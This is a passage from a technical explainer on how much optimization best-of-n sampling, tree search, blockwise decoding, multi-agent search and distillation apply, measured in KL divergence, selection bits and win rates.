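For large n, the differences between the measures become nearly constant. The KL formula approaches log n minus 1, while Hₙ approaches log n plus 0.58. Doubling the number of candidates then adds about 0.69 nats to each measure, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 adds 4.09 nats. The choice of measure matters much more at the small values of n that products are likely to use. At n = 4, the average tail-probability score is more than three times the KL divergence.

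OpenAI's post concludes that best-of-n is suitable only for small amounts of optimization, since reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per answer.

### How the formula spread

An early use of the KL formula appears in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. A table caption gives the formula, and the table lists divergences of 1.2 nats for best-of-8, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.2 for best-of-512. The paper describes best-of-n as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training." Gao and colleagues took the formula from this paper and used it to place their best-of-n results on the same axis as their reinforcement learning results.

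The formula is attractive for plotting true reward against optimization because it gives each point's horizontal position from n alone, with no measurement. The height can also be estimated efficiently, using a method from an appendix to *WebGPT* that reuses one large batch of answers for every n. The method ranks the batch by proxy reward, then weights each answer's true reward by the share of n-answer subsets in which that answer ranks first. With three answers and n = 2, there are three possible pairs. The top answer ranks first in two of them and the middle answer in one, so the estimate is two thirds of the top answer's true reward plus one third of the middle answer's.

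Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still use the formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where they call it the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate." Their largest n is 8,192, for which the formula gives 8.01 nats.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumed that outputs never repeat. OpenAI's post states this as the condition that no single output has positive probability. A language model can't strictly meet this condition, because it builds answers from a finite set of tokens and every answer it can write has positive probability. Many later papers used the formula without the condition. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the true divergence is never higher than the formula's value and can be much lower.

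In their simplest example, a model answers only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and the scorer prefers "yes". Best-of-n returns "no" only if all n samples are "no", which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. With 16 samples, that is 1 in 65,536. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats, or 1 bit), its value when the answer is always "yes".

| Samples, n | True KL for the yes-or-no model (nats) | KL formula (nats) |
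|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 0.69 | 10.00 |

The general proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible answer, ordered from the lowest-scoring answer to the highest. Each segment's length is its answer's probability under the base policy, so picking a random point and returning the answer whose segment contains it reproduces the base policy. Best-of-n does the same with the largest of n random points, so it returns an answer whose segment runs from a to b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ.

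The formula measures how far the point has moved, including movement within a segment. But an observer sees only the answer, not where in its segment the point fell. In the yes-or-no example, "yes" covers the segment from 0.5 to 1. Increasing n from 16 to 60,000 moves the point closer to 1, which adds more than 8 nats to the formula's value but barely changes the model's answers. The formula's error is exactly this movement within segments, added up over all of them.

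Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite number of possible outputs, each with its own score, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. The second assumption is doubtful in practice, since a scorer that counts passed unit tests gives many programs the same score. Mroueh (2024) removed both assumptions in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. His proof lets answers share a score as long as selection doesn't change the relative proportions of those answers, and it uses the same exponential variables whose largest value averages Hₙ. It also gives upper bounds for other measures of the difference between distributions, including total variation, Hellinger distance, Rényi divergences and the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared bound, (n−1)²/(2n−1), grows about half as fast as n.

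### Long answers and short ones

The formula's error depends on how often samples repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent samples from the base policy are identical. If no answer has a probability above δ, the chance of a match is at most δ, so the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is much less than 1. The n² appears because the number of pairs that could match grows as n², as in the birthday problem, where a group of 23 people probably includes a shared birthday because it contains 253 pairs.

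Long answers easily meet this condition. Even if a model gave each of an answer's 500 tokens a probability of 90%, it would write that exact answer only about once in 10²³ attempts. The formula is therefore accurate for 16 candidates, and would be even for 60,000. So 1.84 nats is a good estimate for the drug question, provided that the answers are a few hundred tokens long and the model samples them without narrowing its choices too much.

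The formula can overestimate the divergence for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, on four prompts from a public dataset, scoring responses first by the model's own log-probability and then by a score that favoured brevity. One prompt was "What is the capital of France?", to which the model has few likely responses. With log-probability as the score, the formula's value was well above the true divergence by about n = 20.

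The formula's error can be large. Suppose the model answers this question with one particular sentence 80% of the time, and the scorer rates that sentence highest. Selection can raise the sentence's probability only from 0.8 to 1, so the divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, but the formula gives 2.05 nats for n = 20.

More generally, when n is very large, best-of-n returns the top-scoring answer every time, and the divergence levels off at minus the logarithm of that answer's base probability, though it may not rise smoothly to that level. In one of the paper's test cases, the best of five possible outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. By n = 100, the system nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats, compared with 3.6 from the formula. The divergence stays near 1.4 until n is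 large enough for the rare output to turn up, then climbs towards 9.2 nats, whereas the formula rises steadily throughout.

An average over many prompts can hide this variation. The formula gives the same divergence for every prompt, but at n = 20 best-of-n may move the output distribution by 2.05 nats for a short story request and by only a tenth of that for a question about a capital city. The average of the true divergences is no higher than the formula's value, because the limit holds for each prompt separately. Published graphs that use the formula therefore overstate, if anything, how far best-of-n moved from the base policy to achieve its results.

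### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the true divergence directly requires knowing how every possible answer ranks, which is impractical. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only ε, the probability that the base policy gives to the answer the system returned. A language model can compute this for its own text. The estimate is

(1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log( [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] / ε ).

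The expression treats the returned answer as the best possible one, occupying a segment of length ε at the top of the line, and treats everything below it as continuous. When ε is tiny, the second part is close to zero and the first is close to the old formula. When n is large enough that the answer would almost certainly appear among the candidates, the first part is close to zero and the second is close to −log ε, where the divergence stops rising. For the yes-or-no model with four samples, the estimate is 0.50 nats, between the true value of 0.46 and the old formula's 0.64.

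The estimate never exceeds the old formula's value. The paper conjectures that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of randomly generated cases support this, but the paper does not prove it. The estimate can be noisy because a single run may return a common answer or a very rare one, which give very different values of ε. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise.

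A more recent method needs only the candidates' scores. It applies to soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, estimate the divergence of soft best-of-n from the base policy as log n minus the entropy of the weights. If four candidates have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the estimate is 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45 nats. Equal weights correctly give an estimate of zero, because picking uniformly at random applies no selection.

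Averaged over many batches, this estimate is never below the true divergence, and it is less than log 2 (0.69 nats) above the divergence that soft best-of-n would reach with unlimited candidates. A numerical search suggests that the largest excess is about 0.15 nats. Ordinary best-of-n is the limiting case in which all the weight goes to the highest score. The estimate is then log n if one candidate comes first, or log(n/k) if k candidates tie for first place. When eight of 16 samples from the yes-or-no model are "yes", the estimate is log 2, so it accounts for repeated answers without needing their probabilities.

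Phan and colleagues also tested what happens when the scorer prefers answers that the base policy already favours. They used a model with eight possible outputs, for which they could compute the divergence exactly, and changed which outputs received which rewards while keeping n, the range of rewards and the strength of the weighting the same. The divergence was much smaller when common outputs received the high rewards than when rare ones did. An earlier limit on the divergence, by Aminian and colleagues, was the same in every case because it depends only on those three quantities. The number of candidates shows how much selection is available, but how much of that selection changes the output depends on how far the scorer disagrees with the base policy.

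### How often the selected answer wins

Nats are hard to interpret, so researchers often also report a win rate, the probability that an answer from the new policy outscores a fresh answer from the base policy, with ties counting as half. For best-of-n, the win rate is n/(n+1), which is 80% for four candidates, 94% for 16 and 98.5% for 64. The n candidates and the fresh answer all come from the base policy, so each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The fresh answer is therefore best one time in n + 1, and the selected candidate wins the rest of the time.

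Like the KL formula, the win-rate formula gives an upper limit, because repeated answers cause ties. With the yes-or-no model, the best of n answers is almost always "yes", but so is the answer it is compared with half the time, so the win rate levels off at 75%. Repeated answers affect the win-rate formula less than the KL formula, though. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most (n−1)δ/2, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If δ is one in a million and n is 1,000, the win rate is within 0.05 percentage points of the formula, while the corresponding bound for KL divergence allows an error of 2 nats.

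Win rate also can't exceed 100%, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit. Going from 64 candidates to 60,000 adds nearly 7 nats of KL divergence but can raise the win rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. Measured by win rate, most of the benefit of selection comes from the first few dozen candidates.

These win rates are also measured with the scorer that made the selection. In WebGPT's experiments, people preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, far below the 98.5% that the formula allows. The shortfall presumably arises partly because people disagree about which answer is better and partly because the proxy reward differs from what people want.

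### Sampling until an answer passes

A system can also keep drawing answers until one meets a fixed standard, as in OpenAI's example of an acceptable set. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat". If a random answer passes with probability w, the system needs 1/w draws on average, and the divergence is exactly log(1/w), even if answers repeat. If only "yes" passes in the yes-or-no model, w is 1/2 and the divergence is log 2.

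Keeping the top fraction w of answers applies log₂(1/w) bits of selection by definition, and the KL divergence is the same. If answers don't repeat, the average tail-probability score is exactly one nat higher, because even a single random draw scores one nat on average.

Even if the developer doesn't know w, they can estimate the divergence from the number of draws. If the first passing answer is draw number M, the harmonic number with index M − 1 averages exactly log(1/w). A success on the first draw counts as 0, on the second as 1, and on the third as 1 + 1/2. A single run gives a poor estimate, but the average over many runs converges to log(1/w), and the developer never has to compute the probability of any answer.

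Beirami and colleagues find that sampling to a threshold achieves a higher win rate than best-of-n for a given amount of compute, while best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for a given divergence. With w = 1/16, sampling to a threshold takes 16 draws on average and wins against a fresh answer 97% of the time, since the win rate is 1 − w/2. Best-of-16 also uses 16 draws but wins 94% of the time. However, sampling to this threshold has a divergence of 2.77 nats, and best-of-42 reaches a win rate of 97.7% with slightly less divergence.

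The two methods also distribute selection differently across prompts. Best-of-16 draws 16 candidates whether the question is easy or hard. A fixed threshold applies almost no selection when most answers pass, and a lot when few do. If one answer in 10,000 passes, the divergence is 9.2 nats and the system needs 10,000 draws on average. A developer who sets a threshold knows the minimum score in advance but learns how much selection it took only afterwards, whereas choosing n fixes the number of draws from the start.

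## What number fits a system that searches a tree or runs many agents?

Best-of-n chooses among finished answers that the system drew independently. A chess program instead builds its candidates one move at a time, and many of them share the same first moves. AI agents on a team read one another's results. These candidates and results aren't independent draws, so neither system has an obvious n to take the logarithm of.

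### Counting the lines in a tree

The simplest substitute for n is the number of sequences of steps that a search could follow. If the search has b options at each step (the branching factor) and looks d steps ahead (the depth), the full tree contains b^d sequences. A system that examines them all and keeps the best therefore applies at most d·log₂ b selection bits.

An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so specifying one takes 5.13 bits. A program that looks six half-moves ahead (three by each player) has 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines to consider, and specifying one of them takes 6 × 5.13 = 30.8 bits. The figure of about 30 bits for Deep Blue's choice among a billion options comes from this kind of count.

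A program that uses alpha–beta pruning does not need to examine all those lines. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can skip the remaining replies to that move. If it considers the best moves first, it evaluates about 86,000 final positions instead of 1.8 billion and still picks the same move. Counting the positions evaluated would give 16.4 bits, so making the program more efficient would make it look like a weaker optimizer.

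Different lines can also lead to the same position. Suppose each player makes three moves that don't interfere with any of the others. Each player can make them in six orders, so 36 lines lead to the same position. Counting lines instead of positions adds 5.2 bits in that case, although the program has no more outcomes to choose from.

The opponent's replies are a more serious problem, because the program doesn't choose them. At a depth of two half-moves there are 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines, or 10.3 bits. A program that controlled both sides could pick the best line, but a real one has to pick the move after which the opponent's best reply does the least damage. If the final positions had independent random values, the resulting line would typically beat only about 11% of the 1,225.

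One could count plans instead of lines. A plan includes an answer to every reply, so at a depth of three half-moves it consists of a first move and a response to each of 35 replies. That makes 35³⁶ possible plans, or 185 bits. The same search scores 15.4 bits if we count lines, 10.3 if we count only the program's own two moves, and 5.1 if we count only the move it plays.

Finally, a search that stops before the end of the game needs a scorer for the positions it reaches, and depth and branching factor don't measure how good that scorer is. A program with a perfect scorer could play perfectly by looking one half-move ahead, a count of 5.1 bits, while a 30-bit search with a poor scorer might choose badly.

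Many systems don't have a single search depth. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains that classical chess search explores every line to the same depth, while Monte Carlo tree search grows an uneven tree that goes deeper where moves look promising.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 for computer Go. The best-known version is the one in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, called the prior, and an estimate of the position's value. The search then runs many simulations, each of which has four steps:

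1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree it has built so far. At each position it takes the move with the highest selection score.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Evaluation.** The network estimates the value of the new position. Older versions played the game out to the end with random or simple moves instead.
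4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds the new value to the running average for every move on the path, switching sign at each half-move because what is good for one player is bad for the other. It also adds one to each move's visit count.

The selection score for a move is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior probability, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, sets c to 1.5 and measures value as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

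Suppose a position has had 100 visits. One move has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its bonus is 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.11, so its score is 0.21. Another has a prior of 0.1, 5 visits and an average value of 0.20. Its bonus is 0.25, so it scores 0.45 and gets the next visit. If the network gives a high prior to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply, the move's average value falls and later simulations go to other moves.

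When the search budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits or picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits. The visit counts are therefore the search's output, and dividing each count by the total gives a probability distribution over moves.

### Visit counts as a shift away from the prior

That distribution has a close connection with KL divergence. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that AlphaZero's visit distribution tracks the policy y that maximizes

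average value under y − λ × KL(prior ‖ y), with λ = c√N / (number of moves + N).

The first term rewards moves that the search found to be good, and the second penalizes departures from the network's prior. Since λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, a longer search can depart further from the prior. DeepMind's engineers had designed the selection score by hand, without this optimization problem in mind.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives an intuition for why the two agree. The maximizing policy is the one that gives every move the same selection score. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit reduces that move's bonus, so the scores tend to level out. Grill and colleagues show that if the maximizing policy stays fixed during the search, no move's share of the visits differs from its probability under that policy by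 more than (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. For 35 moves and 800 simulations, that is about four percentage points.

For example, in a position with two moves, the network gives the first a prior of 0.8 and the second 0.2, but the search finds that the second is better by 0.1. With c = 1.5, about 220 simulations bring λ down to 0.1, and the maximizing policy plays the second move 45% of the time. Its divergence from the prior is 0.22 bits. After 22,500 simulations, λ is 0.01, the second move's share is 92%, and the divergence is 1.77 bits. The divergence can't exceed log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 2.32 bits, however long the search runs.

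If the search had instead confirmed the option the network rated most likely, at 0.8, the limit would have been log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, even after a billion simulations. The divergence therefore leaves out computation that only confirms the network's top choice. Similarly, a best-of-n system stays close to its base policy when its scorer agrees with that policy.

The divergence is easy to compute because it needs only the prior and the visit counts at the current position. You can calculate it without knowing how the program pruned the tree or how deep it searched. If the program always plays the most-visited move, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that move's prior.

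The penalty in Grill and colleagues' formula, like Garrabrant's measure, averages over the starting distribution instead of the new one, so the maximizing policy never completely rules out a move that the prior allows. The penalty also depends on the selection score. For the older UCT rule, modified to include a prior, the same paper derives a penalty based on square roots of probabilities. Researchers can still measure the final shift in the usual direction, whichever penalty the search implicitly applied.

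*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual direction from the start and also accounts for errors in the value estimates. Its method shrinks each move's estimated advantage by a factor that depends on how noisy the estimate is. If the noise has the same variance as the advantages, an apparent advantage of 0.1 counts as 0.05, and the policy stays closer to the prior. The method improved a version of AlphaZero on average in tests that included chess and 9×9 Go.

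### Does a bigger search play better?

Board games offer a clean test because winning is the true reward and the amount of search is easy to vary. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Playing strength rose along an S-shaped curve as search increased, and ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search.

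Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. A toy model gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. In this model, each doubling of compute adds one bit of selection, worth about 120 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Jones considered the match a lucky coincidence on the available evidence and hoped to see it tested in other games.

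Braun's chess program allows a rough comparison, although search varies instead of training. Braun trained a small network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, then played it against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, at several search budgets. The table uses the most evenly matched opponent at each budget.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain per doubling since the previous row | Draws in 100 games |
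|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | 24 |
| 100 | 2,456 | – | 18 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 | 56 |

Between 100 and 1,000 searches, each doubling adds slightly more strength than the toy model predicts. By the last row it adds a third as much, and a 41-point advantage corresponds to scoring only about 56%. Part of the decline may come from draws, which become more common as play improves, and part from the two largest budgets exploring several lines at once, which can reduce strength somewhat. Whatever the cause, the strength gained from each extra bit of search varies. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents playing Go on a 9×9 board also grew stronger with more simulations, against an opponent whose budget stayed fixed.

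Tree search with a language model works similarly, with sentences or lines of reasoning as the moves. It is simpler in one way because, as *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) notes, there is no opponent. But more search does not always help. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues applied AlphaZero's method to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared it with their own version, ReSCALE, which changes how the search chooses among moves but keeps the same model and value network.

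| Tokens per problem | AlphaZero's method | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% correct | 55.1% correct |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

Best-of-32 scored 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens. At the largest budget, AlphaZero's method used roughly five times as many tokens and did no better. The search trees showed that this was because the method had put most of its visits into a few branches it favoured early, and larger budgets made the imbalance worse.

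ReSCALE mainly fixes this with a procedure called sequential halving. In the paper's illustration, the search starts with eight possible next lines and can run 24 simulations. It runs one simulation for each line and drops the worse half, runs two for each of the remaining four and drops the worse half again, then runs four for each of the last two and keeps the better one. Going from eight lines to one is 3 bits of selection. With 48 simulations it would still be 3 bits, but each halving would use better estimates. Much of the compute in a tree search goes into scoring options more accurately, which can't be measured by counting the options.

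### Selecting in stages

A search that picks one move or one line of text at a time selects repeatedly before it finishes. The chain rule of KL divergence gives the total. The probability of a complete answer is the probability of its first part, times the probability of its second part given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

KL(new ‖ base) = the sum over stages of the average KL at that stage, given what came before.

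The average is over the earlier parts that the new policy produces. If the chess opponent responds to each position in the same way whichever program it faces, the probabilities of its replies are identical under both policies and cancel out of the ratio, so only the program's own moves contribute to the divergence. A program that departs from its prior by an average of half a bit per move has a divergence of 20 bits over a 40-move game.

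For language models, the simplest staged method is blockwise best-of-n (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*). It draws several candidates for the next block of tokens, keeps the one that a value network rates highest, and continues from there. Suppose the chatbot writes its 500-token answer about a drug in ten blocks of 50 tokens, with four candidates for each. Best-of-4 has a divergence of at most 0.64 nats, so ten blocks give at most 6.4 nats. The model generates 40 blocks in total, or 2,000 tokens, the same as for four full answers.

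To reach the same divergence by choosing among whole answers, the chatbot would need nearly 1,600 of them, or almost 800,000 tokens. Beirami and colleagues extended their best-of-n bound to this method, which they describe as a simple form of tree search that effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete answers.

Ten choices among four candidates come to 20 selection bits, since there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to make them. The 6.4 nats of divergence equal 9.2 bits. The total is lower because the best-of-n formula subtracts a correction of (n−1)/n at each of the ten stages, for a total of 7.5 nats. For selection among whole answers, it subtracts the correction only once.

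Whether staged selection produces better answers depends on the task. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the most favourable case, where the reward of an answer is the sum of separate rewards for its parts. For example, an answer might consist of ten independent yes-or-no choices, each of which a random draw gets right half the time. Picking the best of four draws for each choice gets all ten right 52% of the time, using 40 draws in total. Drawing complete answers instead would take about 760 of them to reach the same chance, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

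Most answers aren't like this, because an excellent opening sentence can still lead to a bad answer. The value network therefore has to predict from the beginning of an answer how good the whole will be. In experiments with a small Google model, Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of whole-answer selection with up to ten times fewer candidates. That reduction is large, but far smaller than the ratio of 1,600 to 4 in divergence.

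The divergence also adds up quickly. For blocks of 16 tokens, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper limits of 2.9 nats with two candidates per block, 9.4 with four, and 27.7 with 16. Whole-answer best-of-n would need about three trillion candidates to reach 27.7 nats. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because policies beyond that point had shown significant signs of overfitting to the reward in earlier work.

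These limits may be well above the true values, particularly for short blocks. If a model gives each of 16 tokens a probability of 90%, it will write that 16-token block 19% of the time, so several of the 16 candidates will probably be identical. The bound for best-of-n is loose when candidates repeat, and the chain rule adds up the excess from every block.

### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, which shows that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. If the agents had worked independently and OpenAI had kept the best attempt, the selection would have been log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

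According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents did not work independently. The company divided them into groups whose members could exchange messages. It asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and put them into new prompts. One of the groups that received these prompts found the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and around 130 billion tokens.

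Sharing intermediate results can make a team far more selective than the same number of agents working alone. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas (smaller results that together give the theorem), and one agent has a 1-in-100 chance of proving any one of them. An agent working alone has one chance in 10²⁰ of proving all ten, so 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly fail. If 1,000 agents instead work on each lemma, and everyone can use any lemma that passes a check, the team will almost certainly prove every lemma and therefore the theorem. Measured against a single agent's chance, this is 66 bits of optimization. The team gains this by keeping the successful parts, as in blockwise selection, instead of discarding every attempt that fails somewhere.

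Sharing can also narrow the search. If 10,000 agents read the same early message and all pursue its idea, their attempts will be similar, and the team may explore little more than a few independent agents would. OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches, which should have helped, but we can't tell from the number of agents or messages how many distinct ideas they tried.

People also made some of the choices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model partway through. If the agents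 are counted as independent, 100 apply 6.6 bits of selection and 10,000 apply 13.3, but the larger team started with the smaller team's result.

KL divergence doesn't require independent attempts, but it requires a base policy, and there are at least two candidates here. One is the team of agents passing messages without any filtering. If each agent samples its text from the model given everything it has read, every message has the same probability as under the base policy, so by the chain rule the total divergence for all 2.7 million messages is zero. Only the filtering and redirection by OpenAI's staff and Codex would add to it. The other candidate is a single agent that starts from the problem statement and receives no messages. The team's divergence from that agent could be enormous, but calculating it would require the probability that the agent writes the same proof alone.

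## Do the numbers measure more than the compute spent?

OpenAI could count the tokens that its 10,000 agents wrote, but the count doesn't show how much selection they did. In best-of-n sampling, compute and selection are tied much more closely. If every candidate costs the same to write and score, then

selection bits = log₂ (compute spent / compute for one candidate).

In best-of-n sampling, doubling the compute adds one selection bit. With 500-token answers and a scorer that uses almost no compute, 8,000 tokens give 4 bits, 16,000 give 5, and 20 bits take about 524 million tokens. Doubling the compute adds at most one bit on the other measures too. Going from one answer to two adds 0.28 bits of KL divergence, and going from 16 to 32 adds 0.95. The same compute gives fewer bits if the scorer uses part of it. If scoring an answer takes as much compute as writing it, the compute for 8,000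 tokens covers only eight candidates, or 3 bits.

Selection bits would just be compute on a logarithmic scale if this conversion always held, but it assumes that the system selects among whole answers. Choosing block by block takes much less compute for the same number of bits. The conversion also counts candidates whether or not the scorer's ranking is meaningful, and it leaves out whatever earlier training contributed to the base policy.

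### Compute without selection

Suppose a fault makes the scorer for the 16 drug answers assign scores at random. The system still writes 8,000 tokens and discards 15 answers, but the one it keeps is a random draw from the base policy. Counting candidates gives 4 bits here and would give about 20 with a million candidates, but in both cases the KL divergence is zero and the displayed answer beats a fresh one half the time.

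A scorer that works some of the time falls in between. If it ranks the 16 answers correctly in half of all cases and at random in the rest, the win rate drops from 94% to 72%. The divergence drops proportionally more, from 2.65 bits to about 0.72. A reliable best-of-16 system almost never returns a below-average answer, so seeing one is strong evidence that no selection took place. With the unreliable scorer, about a quarter of answers are below average, so the system is much harder to tell from its base policy.

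### A better source of candidates

The number of bits measured against a fixed base model can also stay the same while the compute falls. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and a program can check each attempt. A system that samples until it succeeds needs a million attempts on average, or 19.9 bits of search. After further training, the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, or 6.6 bits, so the training has replaced 13.3 bits of search. At 500 tokens per attempt, the system now generates 50,000 tokens on average instead of 500 million. Measured against the original model, the solution still counts for 19.9 bits.

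Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much the computation needed for training depends on the base policy. Their main quantity is the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all answers, of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base policy. Other work averages this ratio over the target policy's answers. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the base policy to get a good one by chance. If the target policy always solves the problem above and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged, the coefficient is a million for the original model and a hundred for the improved one.

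For a simple family of models, Foster and colleagues proved that any training algorithm that learns about the model only by sampling from it must draw at least about that many answers, but it doesn't have to score them all. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses the base policy to pick a small, informative set of answers to score. As the coverage coefficient grows, the algorithm needs more samples but not more scores. This is useful when a person has to judge each answer, but it also means that a record of scored candidates could greatly understate the search behind a result.

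### Distilling best-of-n into a model

Developers can also deliberately replace selection with training. In a process called distillation, they run best-of-n on many prompts and train a model to produce the selected answers directly. As Beirami and colleagues note, Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on answers chosen by best-of-n, and later researchers have designed methods specifically for this kind of training.

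The simplest approach is to imitate the winning answers. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, by Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), instead turns the problem into reinforcement learning. Best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of an answer of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, as long as answers don't repeat. The KL divergence of a model from the best-of-n policy is therefore

KL(model ‖ base) − (n−1) × (average of log u) − log n.

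The last term is fixed, so the model gets closest to best-of-n by maximizing

(n−1) × (average of log u) − KL(model ‖ base).

The first part of the formula is a reward, and the second is a penalty for leaving the base policy. With n = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a reward of −1.6 and a median answer gets −10.4, so the training strongly discourages ordinary answers but gains little from improving excellent ones. To estimate u, the developer draws some answers from the base policy and calculates the fraction that score no higher than the answer being evaluated. The formula also allows fractional values of n, although actual sampling requires a whole number of candidates.

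BOND, introduced by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024, matches the same target using a mixture of KL divergences in both directions. One direction penalizes the model for missing answers that best-of-n would return, and the other for producing answers that best-of-n would avoid. BOND can also work in rounds. If a model already behaves like best-of-2, picking the better of two of its answers is the same as picking the best of four from the original. Training the model to imitate that choice gives best-of-4 behaviour in a single answer, and the next round gives best-of-8.

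If the imitation were perfect, ten rounds of drawing two answers per prompt would reach best-of-1,024, or 10 bits of selection. That takes 20 answers per prompt, compared with 1,024 if all the candidates came from the original model. Doubling the compute in this procedure adds far more than one bit, because each round starts from the improved model. In practice, errors in the imitation would accumulate.

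The divergence measured over these rounds also depends heavily on the choice of base policy. Each round moves the model 0.19 nats from the previous version, for a total of 1.9 nats over ten rounds, but the final model is 5.9 nats from the original. Unlike selection bits, KL divergences don't add up across rounds if the base changes each time.

The table applies this to the chatbot that answers questions about a drug, again assuming perfect distillation and answers that never repeat.

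| System | Answers written per question | Selection bits at inference | KL from the original chatbot | KL from the same model without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, 16 answers ranked at random | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, best of 16 | 16 | 4 | 2.65 bits | 2.65 bits |
| Distilled from best-of-16, one answer | 1 | 0 | 2.65 bits | 0 |
| Distilled from best-of-16, best of 16 | 16 | 4 | 6.56 bits | 2.65 bits |

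The third and fourth systems give the same answers with the same probabilities, but the distilled one uses a sixteenth of the tokens. The developer did the selection once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question.

### Playing without search

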